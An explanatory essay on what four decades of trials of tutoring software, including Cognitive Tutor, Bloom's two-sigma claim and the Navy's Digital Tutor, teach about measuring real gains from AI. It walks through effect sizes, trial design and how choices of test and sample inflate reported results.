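# What the evidence on tutoring software teaches about measuring real gains in AI capability

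## What a tutoring system is and how its effect is measured

An intelligent tutoring system is software that gives a learner hints and feedback during the steps of a problem and chooses what the learner should practise next. Researchers began building such programs in the 1970s. The most widely used is Cognitive Tutor, a family of school mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University. By the 2001–02 school year, more than 125,000 American students were taking its algebra and geometry courses, according to Corbett's *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (2002).

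Tutoring software has a forty-year record of controlled trials, which makes it useful to anyone judging newer AI systems. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 15 studies of Cognitive Tutor and its forerunners. On local tests, which researchers or developers write to match what their program teaches, students who used the software scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on average than students who did not. On standardized tests, which other people write independently of the program, the average advantage was 0.12. The same product appears to have a large effect or hardly any, depending on the test. Understanding how both figures can be right requires knowing what the software does and how researchers measure its effect.

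### Inside the software

Kulik and Fletcher list four parts by which specialists for many years defined an intelligent tutoring system. A model of the subject holds the concepts and rules that an expert would use. A model of the student keeps a running estimate of what the learner has mastered. A set of teaching rules picks the next hint or task, and an interface lets the student enter work and read the response. In Cognitive Tutor, the model of the subject consists of if-then rules. Corbett gives roughly this example: if the goal is to solve X + a = b for X, then subtract a from both sides.

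In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn (2006) described what tutoring programs do as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and selects the next one. The inner loop runs once per step within a problem, gives feedback and hints, and usually updates the estimate of what the student knows.

For an equation such as 2 + 3x = 20, Cognitive Tutor works out the acceptable solutions in advance by running its rules. It also generates some wrong steps from "buggy" rules, which the developers wrote to represent common misconceptions. If a student types 5x = 20, having added the 2 and the 3 and ignored that multiplication comes before addition, the program finds no match among the correct steps and flags the line at once. If the line matches a buggy rule, the program also shows a short message about that error. It gives hints if the student asks for them or keeps failing at the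 same step.

VanLehn wrote six hints for this mistake. They start by pointing to the addition of 2 and 3, go on to the rule of precedence, then to the need to subtract 2 from both sides, and end with the line she should type, 3x = 20 − 2. From there she gets 3x = 18 and x = 6, all within the inner loop.

The outer loop needs to know whether she has now learned the rule of precedence. Cognitive Tutor estimates this with Bayes' rule, in a procedure that its developers call knowledge tracing. The numbers here are invented. Say the program put the chance that she knew the rule at 0.5 before her error. Assume that a student who knows the rule slips 10 percent of the time, that a student who does not know it gets the step right by luck 20 percent of the time, and that any attempt has a 10 percent chance of teaching it. After the wrong step:

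P(she knew it) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

P(she knows it now) = 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.20

So the outer loop picks another problem that needs the same rule. If she gets that step right without help on three problems in a row, the estimate rises to 0.58, then 0.87, then 0.97. Cognitive Tutor typically treats 0.95 as mastery, so she moves on.

Students do not always use the tutor as designed. Some click straight through to the last hint, which gives them the step, and Corbett cites eye-tracking work in which students often did not notice the error messages. The tutor also tends to overestimate mastery. In a study of 25 students using a programming tutor from the same laboratory, the model predicted an average score of 86 percent on a later quiz, but the students averaged 81 percent. Corbett attributes this tendency to shallow rules that some students learn, which work in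 the tutor but fail on the test. The gap is small, but it shows that people's performance with a tool is an imperfect guide to how they will do on a test without it, which matters a good deal for AI.

Older drill software, usually called computer-assisted instruction, has no inner loop. The student solves 2 + 3x = 20 on paper and types x = 4. The program marks the answer wrong and either lets her try again or goes on to another problem. It may also show a prepared explanation if its author anticipated the answer 4, but that explanation relies on a guess about her reasoning, because the program receives only her final answer.

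A language-model tutor differs from both. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Developers turn one into a tutor mainly by writing instructions, such as to give hints and hold back the answer. They don't have to write rules for the equation or list the likely mistakes. The student can type "why can't I add the 2 and the 3?" and get a reply to that question. AutoTutor, an earlier program that taught physics and computing, also used typed dialogue, but it compared each answer with a list of expected statements. A plain chatbot lacks the outer loop. Unless developers add a record of the student and a method for choosing problems, she decides what comes next, and she can ask for the finished solution at any point.

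Most trials of tutoring software have tested more than the software. Koedinger and Aleven write in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* that students spend about 40 percent of their time on the program and the other 60 percent on teacher-led activities. Schools that adopted the algebra course also got a textbook and teacher training. A trial of "Cognitive Tutor" therefore usually compares one whole course with another.

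### Effect sizes and percentiles

One test may run to 100 points and another to 800, so researchers convert differences in scores to a common scale. The effect size is

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose five students in a comparison class score 56, 68, 70, 72 and 84. Their average is 70 and their standard deviation is 10. Five students with a tutoring program score 62, 70, 75, 79 and 89, an average of 75. The effect size is (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. A real trial would need far more students, since with only ten, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points.

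The effect size depends on the standard deviation as well as the gain. In a more varied population with a standard deviation of 20, the same five-point gain would give an effect size of 0.25, even though students had learned just as much. Analysts also disagree about which group's standard deviation to use. Kulik and Fletcher preferred the comparison group's. In the 36 studies that allowed them to check, using both groups' together lowered the average effect by 0.05.

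If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect size translates into a move in rank. Take a student in the exact middle, at the 50th percentile of the comparison group:

| Effect size | New percentile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54th |
| 0.66 | 75th |
| 2.0 | 98th |

The middle row shows the median effect across the 50 evaluations that Kulik and Fletcher analysed, which covered many different programs. The bottom row shows the effect that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1984 for one-to-one human tutoring. The number of percentile points a student gains depends on where they start, because scores bunch in the middle. An effect of 0.66 lifts a student at the 50th percentile to the 75th, but lifts a student at the 10th only to about the 27th.

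### Who is compared with whom

An effect size is evidence that a program caused the difference between two groups only if the groups were alike to begin with. Keen teachers tend to adopt new software first, and their students might have done better anyway. Random assignment uses a lottery to decide who gets the program, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they got it.

Researchers can randomly assign individual students or whole schools. Assigning students is cheaper, but the effects spread to the comparison group. A teacher who has learned a new way of teaching algebra will probably use some of it with every class, and students share what they have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, treats this spillover as a threat to any trial with AI and advises choosing the unit of assignment based on how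 the effects spread. It also warns that people in the comparison group may use an AI model on their own.

Assigning whole schools prevents most of the leakage but makes the estimate less precise, because students in the same school resemble each other. Good school trials are large to make up for this. If 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools, 2,000 students in 20 schools provide about as much information as 126 individually assigned students, before any adjustment for earlier scores.

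The comparison group in these trials normally gets whatever teaching and tools it would have had anyway ("business as usual"). That can be a weak textbook or a strong teacher, and it can now include a free chatbot at home. An effect size measures the program relative to that alternative, so the same software can show a smaller effect if the alternative improves.

Then there is the matter of students who never log in. Suppose 100 students get access to a program and 100 do not, on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The comparison group averages 70. Of the 100 with access, half use the program. These are the stronger students, who would have averaged 74 without it and who average 78 with it. The other half ignore it and average 66. Everyone with access therefore averages 72. From these invented figures an analyst could report any of four numbers:

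| What the analyst compares | Points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access against the comparison group | 2 | 0.2 |
| The same 2 points, divided by the share who used the program (one half) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Users against the comparison group | 8 | 0.8 |
| Users against non-users | 12 | 1.2 |

The 0.2 is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the program whether or not they used it. This is the relevant number for a district deciding whether to buy the software, because the district will have non-users too. The 0.4 is the effect on participants. The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on students who don't use the program and nobody in the comparison group gets access to it. The 0.8 and the 1.2 include a head start that the users already had. Such figures are common in marketing, and a company can produce them without any dishonesty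 by counting only "students who used the product as recommended".

How many students use a program, and how well, depends partly on who runs the trial. In an efficacy trial, researchers test a program under favourable conditions that they arrange, often with extra training and someone on hand when the computers fail. In an effectiveness trial, schools run it under ordinary conditions. Effectiveness trials commonly have lower fidelity, meaning how closely people use the program as its designers intended, and lower dosage, meaning the minutes or sessions a learner actually receives. An efficacy trial can show that a program can work, but it is less useful to a district trying to predict its own results.

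### Capability, assisted results and institutional results

People who evaluate AI systems rely mostly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers compare systems by their scores on it, without any users taking part. A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve. In its best form, it is a randomized trial like those above. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people who intend harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. RAND, an American research organisation, uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, which is the sense that matches a tutoring trial.

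*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses both methods. It studies CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations behind published papers. Scores are now so high that the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. The researchers added a randomized study in which five people worked on 20 papers, either by hand or with an agent. They finished faster with the agent and recovered better when they got stuck. But the group was very small, and all five were coauthors with a stake in the result who knew when they had the AI. There was also no answer key to show whether their reproductions were correct, so the result is about speed.

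The two methods measure different quantities, which are easy to tell apart in tutoring software. A benchmark can measure a program's capability, such as whether it solves 2 + 3x = 20 and explains the solution clearly every time. Whether a student does better with the program also depends on the student, who may skip the hints. Her results can also be measured in two ways, by how many equations she solves with the program open and by how many she solves on an unaided test a month later. She can improve a lot on one measure and not at all on the other.

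The effect of an institution adopting the system is different again. A school that brings in tutoring software rearranges its timetable, retrains its teachers and drops whatever the software replaces, and its exam results reflect all of this. These changes can help students. Koedinger and Aleven describe a project in which teachers wore smart glasses that displayed live data from the tutoring program. The teachers spent more time with the students who had most to learn, and those students in particular learned more. A test of the software alone would have missed this gain. Comparing exam results before and after adoption would not isolate the software's effect either, because a school that buys new software often changes other things in the same year. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise notes that an organisation's performance can rise after it adopts AI because the early adopters were motivated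 or because it reorganised at the same time, even if the AI contributed nothing.

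## 1984 to 2012: demonstrations with effects of one to three standard deviations

### Bloom's two sigmas

Bloom's claim that human tutoring has an effect of 2.0 standard deviations, or sigmas, comes from his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem". Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so he asked researchers to find cheaper methods that were nearly as effective. Developers of teaching software took up the challenge and still quote it. Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, titled his May 2023 talk promoting its AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution".

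Two standard deviations is roughly five years' worth of learning in middle or high school, according to Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), he re-examined Bloom's evidence and found that it consisted almost entirely of two dissertations by Bloom's own doctoral students, Arthur Burke and Joanne Anania. Bloom drew the essay's famous graph freehand, as an illustration, and did not fit it to data. For his table of effects, he used a summary by another researcher, Herb Walberg, who had put the effect of tutoring at 0.40 standard deviations. Bloom relabelled that figure as the effect of "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring" and placed his students' 2.00 at the top of the table.

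The experiments were better than this history suggests. Burke and Anania randomly assigned fourth-, fifth- and eighth-grade students to one of three kinds of teaching for three weeks. Some had ordinary whole-class lessons. Others had "mastery learning", which added quizzes, corrections and further quizzes to whole-class lessons. The rest had a tutor instead of class lessons. The younger children studied probability and the older ones map-making, because these topics were new to them. On the final test, the tutored students outscored those who had ordinary lessons by about two standard deviations.

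The tutored students got more than one-to-one attention, though. Every student took a quiz at the end of each unit. The whole-class students then moved on, but tutored students who scored below 80 percent in Anania's study, or below 90 percent in Burke's, went over their mistakes and took a new quiz, and if necessary another. Bloom wrote that tutored students needed very little of this corrective work, but Anania's data show otherwise. In the third week, her tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz. Burke estimated that the extra work added about an hour of instruction a week. The tutors, who were undergraduates, also got training that the other instructors did not, in which they practised giving feedback, asking leading questions, summarizing often and praising progress.

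The mastery-learning group makes it possible to split the effect. Von Hippel does it this way:

tutoring vs whole class = 2.0

mastery learning vs whole class = 1.1

tutoring vs mastery learning = 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9

Kulik and Fletcher read the same dissertations as 1.2 and 0.8. On either reading, more than half of the famous effect appeared without any tutor, from quizzes, corrections and retests, which software can supply cheaply. The remaining 0.9 includes the effect of the tutors' training as well as the tutoring, and the two can't be separated because no group had the training without the tutoring.

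The choice of test also mattered. In 1982, two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 studies of tutoring in schools. They found an average effect of 0.84 on narrow local tests and 0.27 on standardized tests. Burke and Anania used narrow tests, and without the mastery-learning part their result is 0.9, which looks ordinary next to the 0.84. Cohen and the Kuliks also found that tutoring was about 50 percent more effective when it replaced classroom lessons, as it did in Burke and Anania's experiments, than when it supplemented them.

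Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students had tutoring, found an effect of two standard deviations. The overall average was 0.33 according to von Hippel and 0.40 according to Kulik and Fletcher, and current estimates for human tutoring are similar. Nobody has replicated Bloom's figure of 2.0. The two dissertations are decent evidence that a well-designed package can teach an unfamiliar topic very well in three weeks. Bloom mistakenly presented the result as the effect of tutoring in general, and most people who quote him have repeated the mistake.

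### The LISP and geometry tutors

While Bloom was writing, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the psychologist John Anderson, were building the forerunners of Cognitive Tutor. One program taught the programming language LISP, and another taught geometry proofs. Both checked each of the student's steps against a model made of if-then rules, as Cognitive Tutor later did with equations.

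Suppose the exercise is to write LISP code that returns the second item in a list called names. The answer is (car (cdr names)), because "cdr" drops the first item from a list and "car" takes the first item of what is left. The model might contain a rule such as "if the goal is to get the second item of a list, apply car to the cdr of the list". A student who begins with "cdr" has the order backwards, and the tutor can point this out at the first word, before she finishes the program and sees it fail. In geometry, the rules are theorems. The tutor can check whether a line of a proof follows from the earlier lines and whether it helps to complete the proof.

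Kulik and Fletcher list an evaluation of each program, and both evaluations found an effect of 1.00 on a local test. The geometry study took place in five classes at a Pittsburgh high school in 1986–87 and lasted a quarter of the school year. The programming study had 40 college students, 30 who used the tutor and 10 who did not. They spent an average of 12 hours on five lessons.

These samples are small for such a large claim. With 30 students in one group and 10 in the other, the 95 percent confidence interval for an effect of 1.0 standard deviations is roughly 0.25 to 1.75, using the usual approximation. The tutor probably helped, but it may have helped a little or a great deal. The geometry study had more students, but they were in only five classes, and a good or bad teacher affects everyone in the class.

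The belief that tutoring systems are worth "one sigma" grew out of the laboratory's own summaries. VanLehn traced it to a 1995 article in which Anderson and three colleagues reviewed several of their studies. Two years later, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson reported an average gain of one standard deviation for early versions of Cognitive Tutor. Kulik and Fletcher found that this average combined the overall results of two early reports with only the local test scores from one other study and only the gains for an experienced user of tutoring programs from another. Each choice may have had a reason, but the resulting average reflects what the software could do under good conditions on a well-matched test rather than what a school should expect on average.

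By 2011, according to VanLehn, people in the field commonly believed in a ladder of effects:

| Kind of tutoring | Expected effect | Main source of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted instruction | 0.3 | A review of 165 studies |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 1.0 | The 1995 article by the developers |
| Human tutors | 2.0 | Bloom's essay, from two dissertations |

The expected effect is larger where there is less evidence for it. The ladder also made it easy to see software as halfway to Bloom's goal, and in 2001 Corbett claimed that cognitive tutors were "solving the two sigma problem".

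### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The largest effects in Kulik and Fletcher's collection come from a program that trained sailors to run computer networks, funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Fletcher and Morrison (2014) report in *Accelerating Development of Expertise* that about 2,000 new sailors a year took the Navy's basic course for information technology technicians, but technicians in the fleet referred about 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts on shore. DARPA wanted to know whether 16 weeks of training could replace years of experience.

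Acuitus, the California company that developed the software, began by auditioning experts in half-hour tutoring sessions and chose 24 of them. These experts taught 15 sailors most of a 16-week course, nearly all of it one-to-one, while the team recorded every session. Engineers and subject experts, often the tutors themselves, used the recordings to build the software. Finding the tutors and running the human-taught course took about half of the project's funding.

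A sailor using the finished Digital Tutor works on real Navy network software while the program monitors the work. It infers what the sailor is trying to do and asks questions in typed dialogue, such as why a fix worked or failed. It rarely gives an answer or a direct hint. Everyone spends about the same time on a topic, usually a week, and fast learners get harder problems instead of finishing early as they would in other courses.

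The course combined software with human teaching. Sailors spent about six hours a day with the software and two hours in a study hall of about five students led by a Navy instructor. An outside expert often joined the last study hall of the week to answer the hardest questions. Instructors also supervised the classroom, and the software alerted them when it classified a conversation as beyond its abilities. Fletcher and Morrison don't report how often this happened. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and staff, and nobody has measured what the software would achieve alone.

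#### Two tests against classroom courses

In November 2010, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, compared 20 sailors partway through the Digital Tutor course with 20 graduates of a new classroom course. Kulik and Fletcher give the lengths of training as 8 and 17 weeks, while the institute's own reports give 7 and 19. Sailors in both groups took a written test, repaired faults on virtual copies of Navy systems and traced messages through a network. A board of experienced technicians interviewed 13 of them without being told who had taken which course.

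| Test | Digital Tutor average | Classroom average | Classroom standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults | 26.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 3.19 |
| Written test | 207.9 | 145.8 | 25.2 | 2.47 |
| Tracing messages | 30.4 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 1.12 |
| Interview | 41.6 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 1.10 |

The four effects average 1.97, the figure that Kulik and Fletcher report. The largest, 3.19, comes from a test with 15 faults worth up to five points each. The Digital Tutor students earned about a third of the 75 available points, and many classroom graduates scored zero. Because the classroom graduates' scores were bunched at the bottom, their standard deviation was small, which made the effect size large. Using the standard deviation of both groups together reduces it to 1.90. The classroom graduates could barely do the task, despite having had more than twice as many weeks of training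 as the Digital Tutor students.

The second test, in March and April 2012, compared 12 graduates of the complete 16-week Digital Tutor course with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom programme. The average effect was 3.18 standard deviations. The averages from both tests are so far above the other 48 in the collection that Kulik and Fletcher treated them as outliers.

This time the institute also brought in 12 technicians with an average of more than nine years in the fleet. Over two and a half days, teams of three worked through faults that the organisers had taken from a database of about 20,000 real requests for help. In one of them, a lieutenant complains that he is not receiving email. The cause is a wrong entry in the mail server's routing table, which sends its traffic to the wrong place, and the team has to find the entry and delete it. Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital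 Tutor*, report these results:

| Teams | Faults attempted | Faults solved | Share solved | Harmful changes left behind, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor graduates | 140 | 104 | 74% | 0.14 |
| Experienced technicians | 101 | 52 | 51% | 0.41 |
| Classroom graduates | 87 | 33 | 38% | 0.33 |

The new sailors solved twice as many faults as people with nine years' experience, and did less damage in the process. They scored lower than the experienced technicians in one exercise, in which teams had to find and correct security flaws. The experienced technicians scored 69 percent, the Digital Tutor graduates 44 percent and the classroom graduates 45 percent, although with four teams in each group the difference could be chance. The Navy had recalled the project's main security expert early in the human-tutored course, so the developers had no good tutoring to copy and taught much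 of the subject by lecture. Morrison and Fletcher see this as some support for the method, since the advantage disappeared where the expert tutor was missing. The result also shows that the advantage was specific, since sixteen weeks of excellent training in networks did not make the graduates better at security, a related subject that the course had taught badly.

The sailors from the original human-tutored course had taken part of the same written test in 2009. They averaged 144 points, and the Digital Tutor graduates averaged 158. With 12 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the software seems to have done at least as well as the tutors it copied, which bears on Bloom's challenge. *Digital Tutoring and Accelerating Expertise in Information Technology* (Fletcher, 2013) presented the Navy work under the subtitle "Crossing the 2-Sigma Threshold and Beyond".

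#### How large was the advantage?

In 2012, the evaluators reported an effect size of 1.13 for the Digital Tutor graduates' advantage over the classroom graduates in the fault-repair exercise. In 2014, the same evaluators reported 7.98 from the same data.

The two figures differ because they use different standard deviations. Judges scored teams from 0 to 5 on each fault, and the two groups averaged 3.78 and 1.41. For the first figure, the evaluators divided the gap of 2.37 by the spread of scores from one fault to the next, about 2.1. For the second, they totaled each team's points, divided the gap of about 83 points by the spread between teams in the same group, about 9 points, and reduced the result slightly to correct for the small sample. Neither figure can be compared with an effect size from a school trial, where the standard deviation is the spread between individual students. Four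 teams per group are also too few to estimate a spread reliably. The share of faults solved is a better guide to what the sailors could do.

The written test has a different problem. The 12 Digital Tutor graduates who went on to the practical exercises beat the classroom graduates on it by 3.38 standard deviations, but they also beat the 26 other Digital Tutor graduates who took it by 1.73. Morrison and Fletcher write only that the 12 came from two classes of 20, and do not explain how they were chosen. The 12 classroom graduates, by contrast, scored about the same as the rest of their class.

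When all the graduates who took the test are included, the Digital Tutor's lead falls from about 105 points to about 61. Using the same standard deviation for both, the effect falls from 2.9 standard deviations to 1.7, which is still unusually large. But the same 12 people also repaired the faults, so that result may overstate the course's effect as well.

It is also somewhat unclear how capable the experienced technicians were. In 2012, Morrison and Fletcher described them as representative of people with their length of service, but in 2014, Fletcher and Morrison described them as the "go-to" technicians whom their commands had picked out as especially capable. It is therefore hard to know whether the sailors beat typical technicians or the best ones on their ships.

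#### Did the developers teach to the test?

The written test had 272 questions, supplied by the institute, Navy instructors and the developer of the Digital Tutor. The institute's staff and a Navy command checked every question for relevance to the job. This would have removed trivia, but a developer who supplies questions still knows better than a classroom instructor what the test will be like. The classroom programme also had partly different aims. Its last 16 weeks prepared students for civilian certificates, and much of the teaching followed Microsoft and Cisco course material. Fletcher and Morrison accept that these differences are open to question.

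They answer that this was job training. A school mathematics test samples a much wider subject, so a student taught only what is on the test misses most of the subject. But a sailor who can repair the faults that break ships' networks has learned the job, even if the course aimed at those faults. This is a good defence of the fault-repair exercise, in which the problems came from the fleet's own records and the sailors used the fleet's own software. It is weaker for the written test, which measures job skill only indirectly. In 2010, written scores accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in fault-repair scores among the Digital Tutor students, but the two were almost unrelated among the classroom graduates.

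The evaluation was mostly independent of the developer. However, DARPA commissioned the institute to assess a project it had funded, and the contractor supplied the technical team that ran the equipment during the exercises. Senior Navy technicians and civilian experts did the scoring. The evaluators mention blinding only for the interviews, and even there the board could recognise the experienced technicians by their age and rank. None of this suggests that anyone rigged the result, but a repeat by a team with no connection to the project would be very useful, especially with randomly chosen graduates.

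### What happened to the Digital Tutor

Navy News Service reported that 18 students had graduated from the first Digital Tutor course at the Navy's training site in Pensacola, Florida. The Navy later gave Acuitus a no-bid contract worth up to $45 million for training there, with work due to end in December 2017, according to AFCEA's *Acuitus Awarded Help Desk Training Contract*. In a 2017 survey report, Acuitus reported that several hundred sailors had been trained, a small share of the roughly 2,000 who enter the field each year.

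It is unclear whether the Digital Tutor supplied any of the U.S. Navy's technician training before the Navy reorganised that training in 2019. The Navy described the earlier route as a 19-week basic course, followed for some sailors by a 14-week communications course or an 18-week systems administration course.

The Department of Veterans Affairs also used an 18-week version of the Navy program to prepare former service members for civilian jobs. Fletcher (2017), in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, reports that 100 veterans started and 97 finished. The 86 who looked for work had average starting salaries of $73,000, about what technicians with three to five years' experience earned. Few of the veterans had any earlier training in the field, and only 28 percent had even a part-time job when they started the course. There was no comparison group, however, and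 veterans willing to spend 18 weeks on an intensive course might have found good jobs anyway, though perhaps not at that salary.

Wider adoption has been modest as far as anyone can tell, but cost and incentives are plainer explanations than inflated results. Fletcher and Morrison call the program expensive to build and, at the time, expensive to use. It needed expert tutors, subject specialists and skilled programmers, and the teaching was specific to one job on one set of systems. They also point out that the office that pays for such a program is often not the one that benefits. They estimated that the classroom route costs 62 percent more per sailor, mainly because they counted the seven years of work at sea that a classroom graduate would need to catch up. A training school does not pay for those years, so its budget would show only the price of the software. The estimate also assumes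 the test results are accurate.

Other developers could not easily copy the design either. The independent researcher Matuschak reviewed the published reports in *DARPA Digital Tutor* and found the details "too scant to build on". Synthesis, a newer company that sells a mathematics tutor for children, says it worked with the original team, but Matuschak finds it hard to see much of the Navy program in the product. A former Acuitus employee who says he was largely responsible for the Digital Tutor has founded another new company, Exquisitive, which also seems to focus on early mathematics.

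The more serious gap is that the evaluators tested the sailors within weeks of the end of the course and did not follow them to their ships. The tests therefore did not measure how much the graduates remembered a year later, or whether their ships' networks failed less often. Morrison and Fletcher recommended retesting both groups after 12 to 18 months and suggested looking for an effect in the requests for help that ships send to shore. The Navy already collects those requests, and the faults in the exercise came from them.

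## 2004 to 2023: large trials in ordinary schools

### The federal trial of reading and mathematics software

Most early evaluations involved a few classes or a few dozen trainees, often with the developers nearby. In the 2004–05 school year, researchers working for the US Department of Education began a much larger test ordered by Congress. It covered 16 commercial products for first-grade reading, fourth-grade reading, sixth-grade mathematics and algebra. According to SRI's *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, 439 teachers in 132 schools took part.

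The Institute of Education Sciences (2009), the department's research arm, explains that a lottery within each school decided which teachers got the software. The two groups in each school therefore had the same principal and similar students. Comparison teachers could have borrowed the software from colleagues, but a licensed program is harder to borrow than a teaching method, so spillover was probably small.

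Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) reported the first year's findings to Congress, and Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) added the second year's. Test scores did not differ significantly between classrooms with and without the software in either year, in any of the four groups.

The researchers in the federal trial followed ten of the products into 2005–06, when teachers had a year's experience and new students. This let them test a common defence of disappointing first-year results, that teachers were still learning the program. Mathematica, which led the study, reported that teachers' experience was not systematically related to how the effects changed between the two years.

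Of the ten products, only LeapTrack, for fourth-grade reading, had a significant positive effect. This is weak evidence that LeapTrack works, because if all ten products were useless, researchers using the usual 5 percent threshold would still have about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one significant gain. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I was among the other nine products, according to the product list in Big Education Ape's *The effects of ten reading and mathematics software products on student achievement* (2010), a blog's copy of a summary of the study.

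The software may have worked well in some schools even if the averages don't show it. Results varied substantially between schools in the first year, according to the summary on MERLOT, a library of teaching materials. But with only three or four teachers per school, one unusually good teacher can greatly change a school's result, so some of this variation must be noise.

A smaller trial in Baltimore County, Maryland, had a worse result. Pane, McCaffrey and colleagues reported in 2010 on three years of Cognitive Tutor's geometry course in eight high schools. Students who took the course scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than students who took the district's usual course, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The Cognitive Tutor course also asked teachers to lecture less and let students work out more for themselves, which many teachers found difficult. The lower scores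 may have come from this change in teaching, the software, or both.

### RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor in 147 schools

John Pane of RAND, who worked on the Baltimore study, led a much larger trial of the algebra course with about $6 million from the Department of Education. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) describes the design. The trial included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students. The researchers matched similar schools, then used a lottery to decide which would switch to Cognitive Tutor's textbooks and software. The rest kept their existing algebra courses. Every school took part for two years, with new students in the second.

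In this effectiveness trial, the researchers and Carnegie Learning, which sells Cognitive Tutor, gave schools only the support an ordinary customer would get, including the four days of teacher training that came with the product. The final test was a standardized algebra exam published by CTB/McGraw-Hill.

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* gives these results:

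| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | No significant difference | About 0.20, significant |
| Middle schools | No significant difference | Similar to high schools, not significant |

An effect of 0.20 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. This is a respectable gain for a course that changes only how one subject is taught, when it is used in ordinary schools and measured with a test its developers didn't write. It is also a fifth of the "one sigma" that people in the field had come to expect.

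The estimate is not very precise. An effect of 0.20 is significant at the 5 percent level only if its standard error is no larger than about 0.10. The What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education studies for the Department of Education, did not count the effect as significant under its own rules, either in its 2016 review of the high schools or in its *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026). The Clearinghouse usually sets a stricter threshold when a study reports several results, so the high school effect probably passed the ordinary threshold only narrowly. If so, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.4.

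The Clearinghouse has also changed its rating of the trial's quality. In reviews dated June 2016 and December 2025, it rejected evidence from the trial because the groups analyzed had not been shown to be similar at the start, although the 2016 review seems to cover only the middle schools. Reviewers ask for this evidence when many schools or students drop out, because dropout can make even randomly assigned groups differ. In reviews dated May 2026, the Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating.

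Carnegie Learning summed up the trial with the slogan that its product "doubles math learning in one year". EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* reports that Justin Reich, an education researcher then at Harvard, warned teachers to be wary of it. The slogan has a basis in the second year, when high school students with Cognitive Tutor gained twice as much between the first and last tests as comparison students did. But if an extra 0.20 doubled the gain, the comparison students had gained only about 0.20 in a whole year of algebra. The slogan also leaves out the middle schools and the first year, when the high school estimate was slightly negative.

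### Did teachers learn to use the software properly?

The researchers suggested that the first year went poorly because new technology and materials take time to get used to. This is plausible, and it would encourage anyone selling software, because it implies that disappointing results improve with time. If teachers were learning to use the course as its designers intended, the software's records should show students using it more fully in the second year.

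Israni and colleagues examined records from the 18 high schools with the most complete data, covering 4,460 students. The software divides algebra into sections, and in each one students practise a few related skills. A student normally leaves a section when the program marks those skills as mastered. She also moves on if she runs out of problems, and a teacher can move her to another section at any time.

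| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Median problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Sections that ended in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections that a teacher cut short | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The effect was larger in the second year, even though students used the software less and less in the way its designers intended. The recommended two lessons a week would come to 54 hours a year, assuming 45-minute lessons and a 36-week school year. The median student spent about 62 percent of that time on the software in the first year and 44 percent in the second.

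The change was greatest in Texas, where schools moved almost entirely to customized versions of the course that reordered topics or left some out. The share of sections that ended in mastery there fell from 84 to 59 percent, and the share that teachers cut short rose from 3 to 14 percent. Texas teachers often moved several students out of the same section on the same day, and did so more in the second half of the year. State exams may have been one reason. Across the whole sample, the median student worked on ten units in the second year, up from nine, despite spending less time.

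So the simplest version of the explanation, that teachers learned to follow the design, doesn't fit the logs. Perhaps they learned when to depart from it, skipping topics their students didn't need and spending the time on topics that mattered more. Israni and colleagues similarly suggest that use of the software may have become better suited to individual teachers and students.

One of their results counts against this idea. Students whom a teacher had moved on early at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than similar classmates, with a margin of error of 0.06. But teachers often moved students who had fallen behind, and these students might have scored lower anyway. The researchers adjusted for earlier test scores and background. When they also allowed for a missed factor as important as the earlier scores, the margin of error grew to 0.14, so such a factor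 could account for nearly all of the difference. In any case, teachers cut short too few sections for this practice to explain much of the change between years.

The improvement may instead have happened away from the computer. The logs cover only the two days a week that students were supposed to spend on the software. On the other three days, teachers had to run group work and discussions, which teachers in Baltimore had trouble with. After a year's practice, teachers may have become better at this, and the logs would not show it.

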